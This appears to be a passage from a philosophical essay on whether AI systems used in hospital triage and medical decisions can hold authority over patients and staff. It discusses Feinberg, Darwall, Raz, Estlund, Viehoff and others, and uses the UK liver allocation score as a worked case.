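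A bare demand does not have the same effect. Feinberg's example is a highwayman, who wants his victim's money but doesn't pretend it is rightfully his. If Ana said only that she wanted the bed, she would be in the same position as everyone else who wants it. If she says the hospital promised to continue treatment for two weeks, she gives the staff something to check. They may find that nobody made the promise, or that whoever made it had no power to. But they can't know whether her objection is plausible until they listen to it.

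Feinberg also points out that anyone can say an umbrella is yours, but only you or your representative can claim it. Similarly, a nurse can argue that Ana has a right to stay, but only Ana or someone acting for her can insist on that right or give it up. So if a system predicts from her records what she would probably say, Ana still has not made a claim.

To show what people would lose without rights, Feinberg imagines a place called Nowheresville. Its inhabitants are kind and many have a strong sense of duty, but none of them can claim anything from another as their due, so people who are treated badly don't think they have grounds for complaint. They may make contracts and marry, but they owe the resulting obligations to a sovereign. If one of them breaks a promise to another, only the sovereign can complain.

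A generous hospital could come to resemble Nowheresville if its staff thought their duty to follow the system correctly was owed only to their employer. If Ana lost her bed because of a coding error, they would report the error to management but might not think to apologise to Ana or her family. Feinberg suggests that what people call human dignity may just be the recognisable capacity to assert claims. On that view, the hospital would have insulted Ana as well as harmed her, even if everyone had meant well.

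Feinberg's requirement of a hearing has little value unless the person also gets an answer. If the hospital tells Ana only that it has considered her objection, she can't tell whether anyone did. Showing her the 14 and the 5 again wouldn't answer her objection either if she never disputed them.

### Three kinds of objection

When Ana says "you can't do this to me", she may mean that the estimate is wrong about her. Perhaps the system used an old scan, and her real chance of surviving is 0.8. This objection is about accuracy, and staff can respond by checking the data and rerunning the calculation.

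She may instead mean that the system gives too little weight to something that matters to her. For example, it might count only years of life, when the next two months would let her see her child born. A different measure of benefit might help, but better medical predictions would not. Ben has the same kind of objection if he thinks the system ignores what a year of disability would be like for him.

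Or Ana may accept every figure, agree that the system has measured everyone's interests fairly, and still say that nobody may take her bed. Only this objection sets a right against expected benefit. The others concern whether the system has calculated the benefit correctly, so a perfect calculation would answer them but not this one.

People who design or run a system may treat every complaint as a request for a better calculation, because they know how to provide one. Patients and their advocates can make the opposite mistake by describing a data error as a violation of rights, which may start an argument about principle when a corrected test result would have solved the problem.

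### The UK's liver score

Complaints about the UK's Transplant Benefit Score show how hard it can be to tell these objections apart. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe two statistical models behind the score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. They built the models from the national transplant registry and tested them by simulating how the models would have allocated livers among other patients.

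NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) gives the first offers to patients in the most urgent categories, whatever their score would be. When a liver reaches the main group of adults, a computer program randomly selects one of two lists, with a 10% chance of choosing the list for less common conditions, which is ranked by waiting time, and a 90% chance of choosing the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer.

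On the larger list, the program considers patients whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's. It uses 16 facts about each patient, including age and blood test results, and 6 facts about the donor. It scores each patient by the difference between the two survival predictions and ranks the patient with the highest score first.

An invented example shows how the five-year limit on these predictions can change who ranks first. Over the next five years, a 65-year-old woman would live 1 year without a transplant and 4.5 years with one, so her benefit is 3.5 years. A 30-year-old man would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 4.5 years with one, so his benefit is 2 years and she ranks first. If the limit is removed, the predictions without a transplant stay the same, but those with one rise to 12 years for her and 35 for him. Her benefit is then 11 years and his is 32.5, so he ranks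 first, although he is no more ill than before.

In April 2025, PSC Support and six other patient organisations responded jointly to an official review of the scheme. They asked the service to consider life-years beyond the limit, now that more data exist, and to include quality of life. One patient had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work. Another, aged 27, had secretly planned to end their life if things got any worse.

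These objections concern what the score counts. A longer time limit and a measure of symptoms could meet them, and neither change requires accepting that a right overrides benefit. The objection to using age at all is more ambiguous. If using age makes the models mispredict how long young people will live, the problem is accuracy. But some patients might say that nobody should rank them lower because of their age even if age predicts benefit perfectly, which would be a claim of right. Older patients could make the same claim against a reformed score that counted every future year.

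The evidence on the scheme's results does not settle these complaints. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The lower figures are encouraging, but comparing different years can't show how much of the improvement the scheme caused. Deaths within a year also don't measure what a 30-year-old loses when the scheme doesn't count decades of possible life.

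The official response went beyond defending the score. PSC Support's later statement, *NLOS*, describes a September 2025 draft of the review. The draft recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, and that the score should reflect need, including quality of life. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. PSC Support argues that appeals can work only if patients can see and understand their scores. Such appeals would give patients the kind of hearing Feinberg describes, which matters even to those whose appeals fail.

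Patients contributed to the review, but its recommendations go to the medical director and senior management of NHS Blood and Transplant, according to the British Liver Trust. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score, which includes age among its inputs. Later that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reported that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required. The delay has its own drawbacks. PSC Support, citing the draft, says that some adjustments agreed earlier had not been implemented after more than five years.

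### Can benefit explain rights?

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect, and he justified that protection by its general utility. He gave particular importance to security because people can't enjoy much else if others may take it from them at any moment.

Ana can use this argument. If hospitals moved patients whenever doing so would increase total life-years, people might avoid admission or lie about their condition. Suppose the fear caused by each transfer led to the loss of 10 life-years among other people. Moving Ana would then produce 14 − 10 = 4 life-years, fewer than the 5 from leaving her. A system that ignored this effect would overestimate the benefit of moving her, and on Mill's view it would be wrong by its own standard.

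But if Ana's right depends on those 10 years, a hospital could weaken it by moving patients secretly. Many defenders of rights think secrecy would make matters worse. Mill could reply that secrets come out, and that a general rule against such transfers does more good than allowing exceptions. But he accepted exceptions in emergencies. He wrote that to save a life it may be a duty to steal medicine, or even to kidnap the only qualified doctor and force him to help. Someone who accepts that could hardly give Ana an absolute right to her bed.

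Mill's views are more favourable to Ben. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something. He thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly. That argument would be weaker if an AI system could predict Ben's future better than he could. Mill also argued that people develop their abilities by choosing for themselves and that a life of one's own design is part of living well. Better predictions would not affect this argument.

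Amartya Sen proposed another way to reconcile rights with concern for outcomes in his 1982 article *Rights and Agency*. He treated the fulfilment of rights as one of the goals by which to judge outcomes, so that a violation makes an outcome worse apart from any suffering it causes. In his example, a woman can warn a friend that a gang plans to beat him only if she breaks into someone else's room to find out where he is. Sen's approach can permit the break-in because it would prevent a much worse violation, whereas a strict constraint against breaking in would forbid it.

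The same reasoning could work against Ana. Suppose another hospital will wrongfully disconnect two patients unless Ana's doctors disconnect her. If the aim is to minimize violations, her doctors should disconnect her, because one violation is better than two. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it because it would still allow using one person as a means of protecting others.

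Sen's partial answer was to let the value of an outcome depend on the position of the person judging it, so Ana's doctor could regard disconnecting her as worse than an observer would. This protects Ana better than simple addition does, but it makes the calculation harder to automate. A system that gives everybody the same ranking leaves out who would commit the violation.

### When other people have claims too

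The defence of Ana's right has so far treated the waiting patients mainly as a source of life-years, but they can assert rights too. Feinberg was cautious about rights to scarce goods. He thought a person in need always has a kind of claim, but that when there isn't enough for everyone, there may be no particular person with a duty to meet it. This reason for caution is weaker in intensive care, where the waiting patients can name the hospital, the doctors and the bed. They can't all have a valid right to the bed at once, but each could have a right to fair consideration for it.

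Whether Ana's claim is stronger than theirs depends partly on whether moving her counts as killing her or as ending a form of help. If it counts as killing, she can appeal to the right not to be killed, which almost everyone accepts, while the others are asking for help. If it counts as ending help, all three patients are asking the hospital for the same thing, and Ana's only advantage is that she got there first. Medical bodies that disagree about withdrawing treatment are partly disagreeing about whether it is killing or ending help.

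A defender of the transfer can also argue from what the patients would have wanted beforehand. If, before any of them fell ill, all three had an equal chance of ending up in Ana's position, a rule that lets her stay would give each of them 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, expected life-years. A rule that moves her would give each 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.7. All three, including Ana, would have had reason to choose the second rule. Thomson used an argument of this kind to explain when someone may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one.

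The argument is strongest when people don't know which position they will be in. Someone with a chronic lung disease knows that she is more likely than her neighbours to be the patient with the poor prognosis, so she may have had no reason to agree. Even if Ana would have agreed, she never actually did. A hypothetical agreement may show that a rule is fair, but it does not release the staff from a duty as her actual consent would.

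The UK's liver policy covers a similar conflict. If a hospital has accepted a liver for one patient and another patient then becomes a super-urgent case, the second patient's hospital must ask the first hospital to give up the liver. But NHS Blood and Transplant says that once the first patient knows about the offer, nobody should withdraw it unless both surgeons agree. The rule gives the first patient's expectations some weight, even against greater urgency, but it leaves the decision to the surgeons and gives the patient no power to refuse.

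## The case that knowing better gives no right to command

Under the UK's liver policy, the two surgeons would still decide who gets the liver even if a program could predict better than either of them which patient would gain more. Some philosophers think the surgeons should decide, because a source can be correct about what somebody should do and still have no authority to make them do it. These philosophers don't need to show that Ana or Ben has a valid right. They could agree that the staff should move Ana and still deny that the system's recommendation gives anyone a duty to move her.

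### What makes you boss?

The political philosopher David Estlund argued for this view in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. Caplan thought that voters hold irrational beliefs about economics and that people who know better should have more power. "You might be correct," Estlund wrote, "but what makes you boss?" He called Caplan's reasoning the *expert/boss fallacy*, because "I should rule" doesn't follow from "I'm right about what the law should be".

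Caplan could fill the gap by adding the premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. Estlund tests this premise on Catholics. If it were true, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else as long as they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, they could decide for themselves whether they were. Replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument, and neither would replacing them with a software company.

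Estlund proposes that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable across a wide range of views that are neither crazy nor vicious, even though many of them will be mistaken. Philosophers call these *qualified points of view*. A qualified person can reject the experts' claim without proof against them. For example, they might suspect that highly educated people share some trait that narrows their moral vision. Caplan controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research, but Estlund replied that it would not be unreasonable to suspect further factors that nobody has yet thought to control for.

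The developers of the system in Ana's hospital might claim that it predicts survival better than doctors do, and that it is right about when two strangers' remaining years of life outweigh hers. If the records support the first claim, nearly every qualified point of view could accept it. The developers could not expect the same agreement on the second, since respectable medical bodies disagreed during the pandemic about when to take a bed from a patient. Testing the system for every known bias would not remove that disagreement.

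Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed, but explained in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* that he had never denied that there could be legitimate bosses, only that knowing best was enough to make someone one. Even if the Pope or Estlund's mother does know best, that wouldn't justify their rule.

Caplan next replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, that "because I know best" still sounds much better than "because there are more of us". He regarded the average American's economic views as at least moderately crazy and vicious, so those views might not count under Estlund's own test. If Estlund answered that they were reasonable because so many people held them, popularity would decide whose objections mattered, and the defence of democracy would be circular. Caplan asked how wrong a majority could be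 before it was too unreasonable to be boss.

*On Bosses* predates this challenge and doesn't answer it. Estlund's original statement offers part of a reply, because it defines qualified views by their content, not by how many people hold them. But Estlund admitted that the boundary between qualified and unqualified views needed work. Until someone draws it, a hospital that wants Ana's bed can call her objection unreasonable.

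### Recognising a moral expert

An argument against rule by experts would be safer if it didn't need this boundary, and Viehoff (2016) offers such an argument in *Authority and Expertise*. He grants that some people know better than others what morality requires. He starts from an account much like Raz's, on which an expert's authority makes up for the unreliability of the people who obey. But authority can make up for this only if those people can tell whom to obey, which Viehoff calls the *identifiability condition*. They must be better at working out who has authority, and what that authority directs, than at working out directly what to do.

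Suppose a doctor decides correctly 70% of the time on her own, and one of several competing systems is right 90% of the time. If the other systems were always wrong, following a system would improve her decisions only if she picked the good one more than about 78% of the time (0.78 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7). But if the others were right half the time, picking the good one just over half the time would be enough, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. So Viehoff's condition is too strict when the second-best source is still fairly good, though he is right that the benefit depends on her ability to choose.

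People can often recognise expertise they don't have. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Moral expertise is harder to recognise, because I can judge someone's moral record only by my own considered view of the same questions. Looking at how they reach their judgements doesn't remove this problem. Traits that are easy to detect, such as a lack of bias, don't identify one person as the best judge, and I would have to use my own moral judgement again to detect the traits that do.

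People with different moral views will therefore identify different experts. Viehoff argues that this defeats political authority based on expertise, because a government needs authority over most of the population, so most people would have to recognise the same expert. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale in Ana's unit. A nurse who thinks withdrawing treatment is killing and a doctor who thinks it is merely ending help would probably trust different systems, each with good reason, given her own moral views.

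Viehoff allows one exception that is relevant to emergencies, when people often have to act before they have had time to think. If a doctor later reconsiders her hurried decisions and usually ends up agreeing with what a colleague said at the time, she has evidence that the colleague judges better under pressure. She could test a machine in the same way, which partly answers the worry that nobody can check a system's moral verdicts. A good result would justify following the machine when she has no time to reflect, but not against her considered judgement. The test would also mislead her if the machine's persuasive explanations changed her mind.

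People might also benefit from obeying an expert they don't recognise as one, as a child benefits from obeying a parent simply because they are the parent. Viehoff doubts that this would work for long in politics. Authority brings rewards, so people without expertise have an incentive to acquire whatever feature the public uses to decide whom to obey. If the public doesn't know why that feature matters, it can't tell when the feature has stopped being a good guide. An AI developer would have a similar incentive. If users judged a system by its confident tone or familiar brand, the developer could supply either without making the system more reliable.

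None of this rules out expert authority on narrower matters. Viehoff imagines that someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger how to do it. The passenger already has a duty to try to save the victim, and following the doctor is the best way to fulfil it, so the passenger ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. The doctor needs no special knowledge of morality to have this authority. But if the passenger had no undefeated reason to save the victim, the doctor's orders wouldn't create one.

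An AI system could guide a nurse through a resuscitation on the same terms, but those terms would not allow it to direct Ben's surgeon to operate. If Ben's right to refuse is valid, it defeats the surgeon's reason to operate, however good the system's surgical instructions are. In Ana's case, the instructions would rest on the assumption that the staff should free the bed, which is the point in dispute.

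Viehoff also separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that we ought to obey experts because they are experts. The second is that experts should fill positions that have authority for some other reason, such as the need to coordinate. He rejects the first for politics and accepts a weak form of the second, in which reliability is one reason among others for choosing an office-holder but doesn't entitle the expert to the job. Respect for experts might mean listening carefully to them or giving them trophies, but it is unclear why it should mean obeying them.

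### Demands and accountability

Viehoff's argument depends on facts about people's moral disagreements, and he accepts that it would lose force if those facts changed. Stephen Darwall's argument does not have this limitation. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) describes two ways to get someone who is standing on your foot to move. You could get him to see that you are in pain and that your pain is bad. That gives him a reason to move, but anyone who could relieve the pain has the same reason, and an involuntary grimace might convey it as well as words. Or you could demand that he move. If he accepts the demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it, and grounds for complaint if he stays put.

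Darwall calls the second kind of reason *second-personal*, because it depends on what one person can demand of another. He defines it as part of a set of four ideas:

| Idea | Darwall's definition, in simplified form |
|---|---|
| Practical authority | You have it over me if I have a second-personal reason to comply with your valid demands and must answer to you for doing so |
| Valid demand | A demand that your authority over me entitles you to make |
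| Responsibility to someone | I am responsible to you if you have the authority to make some valid demand of me |
| Second-personal reason | A reason that comes from such a demand, and for which I am accountable |

Darwall makes the definitions circular on purpose. He thinks we can't show that one of these concepts applies to someone without already relying on another of them. In particular, the fact that an outcome would be desirable can't establish that someone has the authority to demand it. A survival estimate of 0.9 describes how Ben's life may go. Raising it to 0.99 would give him a stronger reason to have surgery, but he still wouldn't have to answer to anyone for declining.

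Even a strict rule isn't enough to create accountability. Darwall describes a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet, and may treat the rule as replacing all his other reasons, but denies that he owes this to anybody. He could not consistently accept that anyone has a right to this care. A society of such people would be much like Feinberg's Nowheresville.

Giving someone an order also assumes something about them. Suppose a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups and reminds him that she can put him in detention. If this is an order and not mere coercion, she must suppose that he can recognise her authority and blame himself for disobeying. Although she outranks him, she treats him as someone who can hold himself to account. Advice assumes less, because I can advise you to take your medicine and ask you to trust me without supposing that you could ever see the reason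 for yourself.

### The financial expert and the alarm clock

According to the abstract of Darwall's *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Raz's normal justification thesis provides "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. In his best-known counterexample, Darwall imagines that he is saving for retirement and would profit by obeying a financial expert. He also supposes that he has no sufficient reason to decide for himself, which is meant to block the reply that autonomy matters more than a good pension. The expert seems to pass Raz's test, yet Darwall has no duty to obey her.

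McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reconstructs Raz's answer. Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority but denies that she passes the test. Because she is an expert, Darwall should believe that the fund she names is the one to choose if he is going to invest in a pension. He then knows what she knows about the choice, and treating her words as an order would not improve it, so she has only epistemic authority.

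Unlike expert advice, a traffic rule can change which action is best. When a legislator tells everyone to drive on the left, the left becomes the better side because other drivers will follow the instruction. Raz's examples of instructions that do more than pass on expert opinion either work this way or turn a vague limit into a definite one.

The reply rescues the thesis, but it implies that much of what looked like practical authority under Raz's test is a matter of belief. For instance, a trainee who does better by following a system's drug doses may only be believing an expert. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011), which mostly defends Raz, also points out that it is hard to decide how strong to make his requirement that legitimacy be knowable. A requirement that is too weak makes it implausible that the subject is under any authority, while one that is too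 strong leaves only epistemic authority.

Darwall has to accept that no benefit, however large, can create authority unless a relation of accountability already exists. Many consequentialists would reject this from the start. As Star and Delmas note, it implies that even if protecting certain rights produced the most happiness, this wouldn't show that people have those rights. To explain where authority first comes from, Darwall says that we presuppose it whenever we make claims on one another. This may not reassure someone who doubts that the presupposition is true.

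Raz and Darwall agree more about Ben's case than their dispute suggests. If the system's only advantage over Ben is that it better predicts whether surgery would extend his life, Raz would tell him to believe the prediction, but neither philosopher would say that he must obey the system.

Another of Darwall's examples, a talking alarm clock, is closer to an AI system than the financial expert is. The clock plays a recording of "You must get out of bed now!", and its owner may do better by treating this as a binding order. Darwall thinks it absurd to conclude that the clock has authority over its owner or that anyone could blame the owner for disobeying it. He thinks the same of a person hired to stand by the bed and provide an "authority experience".

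Star and Delmas accept the conclusion that he finds absurd. They suggest replacing the hired person with a life coach who really knows what is good for the client. The client would be foolish to stay in bed, even if nobody should blame him morally, and they think this is enough to give the coach practical authority. They see no reason to deny it to an alarm clock that reliably gets people to do what they already have reason to do. On their minimalist conception, practical authority is just normative authority over action, in the same way that epistemic authority is normative authority over belief.

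The main difficulty for Star and Delmas is that the coach's authority may come from the client having hired him. They compare him with a stranger who has secretly collected highly accurate information about you and arrives with a life-changing instruction. Most people would deny that the stranger has any authority. Darwall can explain this by the lack of an agreement, but Star and Delmas reply that you also have no well-founded reason to trust the stranger. We can separate these explanations by supposing that the stranger has a flawless public record. Many people would then have good reason to believe him but would still resent being told what to do. That reaction favours Darwall, and it applies equally well to software that has read a patient's records without permission.

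If the system has authority over Ben in Star and Delmas's sense, he may be imprudent to refuse surgery. But it doesn't follow that he wrongs anyone by refusing, or that the surgeon may operate against his will.

### Machines that can't answer for what they direct

Darwall argues that whoever makes a demand enters a relation in which each party can hold the other accountable. That suggests a more direct argument against obeying machines. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) considers AI systems in superior roles, such as supervisor or teacher. If exercising authority requires a capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack, the paper argues that a system could only behave as if it had authority, like a child whose older siblings may play along with her orders but have no obligation to obey them.

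Earp and colleagues present this as a supposition and decline to settle it. Darwall's account gives a reason to accept it. If a doctor directs Ana's transfer, she can ask him to justify it, and if he was careless, her family can blame or forgive him. If the transfer is directed by a system that can't answer for anything, they can only question, blame or forgive the people behind it. But a capacity for responsibility wouldn't be enough to give a system authority, since the siblings wouldn't have to obey a stranger who was fully responsible. A future AI system that could answer for its conduct would overcome one obstacle, but Estlund could still ask what gave it the right to command.

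People may obey such systems whatever philosophers conclude. Earp and colleagues imagine an AI teacher that explains things at least as well as a skilled human, notices when pupils are confused, and tells them to hand in their homework. Pupils and parents might come to feel, perhaps wrongly, that the pupils have an obligation to obey the system itself, and not just the school that installed it.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) explains why a feeling like this can't make power legitimate. Someone can call police use of facial recognition illegitimate without claiming that most people disapprove of it. Public approval can also be mistaken, as it was when Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations because the public didn't yet know of their misconduct. Stone and Mittelstadt think that people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems, which look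 objective and often have secret workings. People are also reluctant to question anything that has become part of daily life.

Accuracy doesn't confer legitimacy either. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt ask who holds a power, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how the power is used. They don't justify this person or company holding it at all. An excellent investment record doesn't entitle you to run the finances of a friend who wastes money.

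For Stone and Mittelstadt, the "who" is always a person or an organisation, never the software. Ana should therefore ask which person or organisation has power over her, and whether a legitimate process gave it that power. The intensive-care unit may already have legitimate power to allocate beds, and using a computer need not cast doubt on it. But if an outside firm chose to count life-years and add them across patients, that firm has acquired power over her without any legitimate process. Stone and Mittelstadt see the same problem in the American courts, where the firm Northpointe gained influence over pretrial detention through its risk-assessment tool, COMPAS. Their complaint would still apply if the tool were more accurate.

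Stone and Mittelstadt are less certain about what would confer legitimacy. One candidate is Rawls's idea of *public reason*, which requires power to rest on principles that no reasonable person would reject. They doubt that such principles are specific enough. Reasonable people can agree that citizens have equal basic rights and still disagree about how many wrongful detentions to accept to prevent a crime, or how many of Ana's years to trade for someone else's. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, because it gives people equal influence even when they can't agree. It would at least give Ana a say in the rule before she became ill, though she could still be outvoted.

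### When the governor far outstrips the governed

Hospitals can check a survival system's record and stop using it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what would follow if an AI system were so much more intelligent than everyone it governed that people lost abilities like these. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons officials give them and to tell when officials are interfering arbitrarily.

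Rost sets out six conditions that any artificial governor would have to meet:

- legitimacy, meaning that it satisfies some defensible theory of rightful authority
- accountability, meaning that people can see its reasoning, make it justify its decisions and impose consequences
- corrigibility, meaning that human institutions can correct it or shut it down
- non-domination, meaning that people can effectively contest and control its power
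- subsidiarity, meaning that it decides only what lower levels of government cannot
- resilience, meaning that the arrangement degrades gracefully under stress

He finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutions might fix two of them, by limiting the governor's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two would remain even in well-designed institutions. Citizens couldn't assess justifications they couldn't understand, and they would be permanently exposed to a power they couldn't control. The second problem draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Rost concludes that these two problems require new theory.

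He also finds that the safeguards would weaken together. Courts, legislatures and auditors can normally compensate for one another's failures. But if they all depend on people understanding what the governor is doing, they all lose their value when people can't understand it.

The verdict depends partly on Rost's strict standard, under which a proposal that fails any one of six conditions is inadequate. He concedes that existing bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts don't perfectly meet them all. He also assumes that the gap in ability is radical and permanent, so his analysis has little bearing on a program that ranks patients for beds. It does count against the idea that a system would gain a better claim to rule as it became more intelligent, because the greater the gap, the less people could do to check the system.

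### Authority without a person

Legislatures and courts hold authority, although neither is a person with a conscience. Viehoff says his argument about experts applies, with adjustments, to bodies such as legislatures. A critic may say that if a committee can direct people without having a mind of its own, it seems arbitrary to require a machine to have one.

The comparison shows that authority needn't belong to an individual human being. But institutions have members who can explain a decision, change it, or lose their jobs over it. Each member of the ethics committee in RD's case could feel guilty, even though the committee itself could not, and his family had people to question. A machine would have this kind of accountability only through the people or institution responsible for it, such as a hospital.

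Drivers have a duty to stop at a red light, but they owe obedience to the law that put the light there, not to the light itself, which is not responsible for anything. Similarly, an AI system could give equally binding signals in a hospital. If its signals were wrong, the staff could object to whoever adopted it.

The reply is weaker if the institution's members can't explain or control what they have adopted. A manager who says only that the system ranked Ana third can be questioned but can't give her a reason. Earp and colleagues warn that AI systems can hide who is in control, with the provider keeping more influence than it admits while the people operating the system take the blame. A hospital in this position would find its own claim to authority harder to defend, even though the machine had gained none.

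### When refusing costs lives

A more practical worry is that people will die if others refuse to accept the machine's authority. If the machine is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, always ignoring the machine leads to 20 more mistakes in every 100 decisions than always following it, and in intensive care some of those mistakes would be fatal.

Most of these deaths could be avoided without giving the machine authority, because the doctor can believe it without owing it obedience. If she ignores a good survival estimate out of pride, she wrongs her patient. An important enough purpose can justify an act without giving anyone a right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about apartheid South Africa, where the regime was illegitimate but preventing murder was an overriding reason to let it enforce laws against murder.

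The same reasoning covers Ana's transfer. If moving her is right, the staff should do it because two other patients need the bed, and those patients can complain if the staff refuse. Their complaint would be about how the staff treated them, not about whether the staff disobeyed a computer. If moving her is wrong, the recommendation doesn't excuse it. Ben's refusal puts nobody else's life at risk, so the objection gives the surgeon no new reason to override him.

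Coordination cases are harder for this view to explain. Suppose a fire cuts several wards off from the hospital's management, and a system assigns each ward to a different staircase. If all the nurses used the nearest one, it would be blocked. Each nurse should follow the system even if she thinks another staircase would have been slightly better, because the other wards are acting on the same plan. The instruction is more than a report of what was already best, so Raz's reply to Darwall doesn't reduce it to expert advice. By Raz's test, the system might have practical authority during the fire, even though nobody had given it any.

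Darwall could say that a nurse who ignores the plan must answer to the people she endangers on the stairs, and that she owes the system nothing. That seems right about whom she wrongs. But she would still have to follow the system's instructions because it issued them, so Darwall's account and Raz's would require the same thing of her in the emergency. The two accounts would differ afterwards, if the system had sent a ward's patients to a locked door and their families wanted someone to answer for it.

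## The case for advice without authority

Even if a machine cannot command anyone, a doctor still has to decide what to do with its output. If she ignores it, she wastes a good predictor. The middle position is that she should treat a recommendation as one reason to weigh among others. Most defenders of this position have designed advisers for individuals who want to live up to their own values, and their examples tend to involve groceries and restaurants. A hospital is a harder test because the doctor's decision affects someone else.

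### Two designs for a moral adviser

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would tell people what they ought to do according to their own principles. The paper begins with everyday cases in which people fail to follow those principles. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. A shopper who cares about hens may choose eggs by the picture on the box. The user of an *artificial moral advisor* would enter her principles, or answer questions about sample situations from which the software could infer them. The software would then gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well each fits her principles.

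This software is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome, stays dispassionate and judges consistently. Firth's observer would reach the same verdict for everybody, whereas the advisor's verdicts about what a user ought to do depend on that user's principles. A strict utilitarian's advisor would base its verdicts only on expected utility, while a Catholic could choose a version set up by Catholic experts. Two doctors who consulted their own advisors about Ana could therefore get opposite answers from the same survival estimates.

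Users would be free to reject the advice, and Giubilini and Savulescu think even unwelcome advice would be useful. Suppose the software tells a man with utilitarian principles to give away half his income. He may decide to give a third instead, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian. Either way, he has compared a principle with a judgement about a case and adjusted one to fit the other, which philosophers call seeking *reflective equilibrium*.

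A panel of moral experts would give the advisor "moral filters" so that, for instance, it never advised anyone to kill or steal, whatever the user's values. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing is sometimes justified, but they think such cases are very rare and that users need only know the software can't help with them. In intensive care, the filter would be controversial, because it would stop the advisor from recommending Ana's transfer only if disconnecting her counts as killing, which is disputed. Whoever writes the filter would have to settle that question before any doctor entered her own principles.

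Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that this design gives users too little to do. Once they have entered their values, they can only accept or reject the result, and they needn't understand how their values led to it. Without the software, they would decide as badly as before. Savulescu himself, writing earlier with Hannah Maslen, conceded that a similar system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

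Lara's alternative, SocrAI, would ask questions and leave the verdict to the user. The user would propose an answer, and SocrAI would ask what they mean by a word, whether the facts support the answer, whether two of their claims contradict each other, and how the situation looks to the other people involved. It would hold the user to standards of good reasoning without promoting its own values. If a doctor said that Ana should stay because she was there first, SocrAI might ask whether arriving ten minutes earlier would be enough.

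Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also prefer the Socratic design, and they explain the difference with an example. If you tell a friend that it is raining, her belief depends on your reliability, but if you point to the window, she can see for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" tells people the moral answer, while an "inspiration machine" gets them to look for themselves.

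They add that phrasing doesn't determine which kind of machine someone is using. The question "Are you *sure* you want to order steak?" conveys a verdict, while a blunt assertion can make people think if they treat it as something to argue with. This would make it hard for SocrAI to be neutral. Asking Ana's doctor what she was going to tell the other two families would push her towards the transfer, and asking what she was going to tell Ana would push her away from it. The designers would have to decide which question to ask first.

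Questioning also takes time that Ana may not have, and it may not end the disagreement, since two doctors can defend opposite answers with consistent, well-informed arguments. Questioning may be more useful before a crisis. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) distinguishes preparatory assistance, which trains people in advance, from assistance on the spot. Staff could spend months arguing with a Socratic assistant about invented patients, and then need only facts and options from the system at the bedside.

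### Moral conclusions taken on trust

Lara and Landes and colleagues want to avoid *moral deference*, which means accepting a moral conclusion because a source states it, without understanding why it is true. People accept facts this way all the time, so it isn't obvious why morality should be different. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. He assumes that moral questions have true answers and that some people know them. He thinks there would be something wrong with a person who simply deferred to the app, even if we knew it was reliable, though nobody thinks less of a visitor who follows a map.

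Howell doesn't find every kind of deference equally troubling. The table applies three of his categories to Ana's unit.

| Kind of deference | What the user takes on trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Facts that bear on the moral question | A doctor accepts the survival estimates |
| Derivative | How her own values apply to the case | A doctor who values both saving lives and loyalty to patients asks which should prevail here |
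| Foundational | The values themselves | A doctor with no view of her own asks whether gains to different people may be added together |

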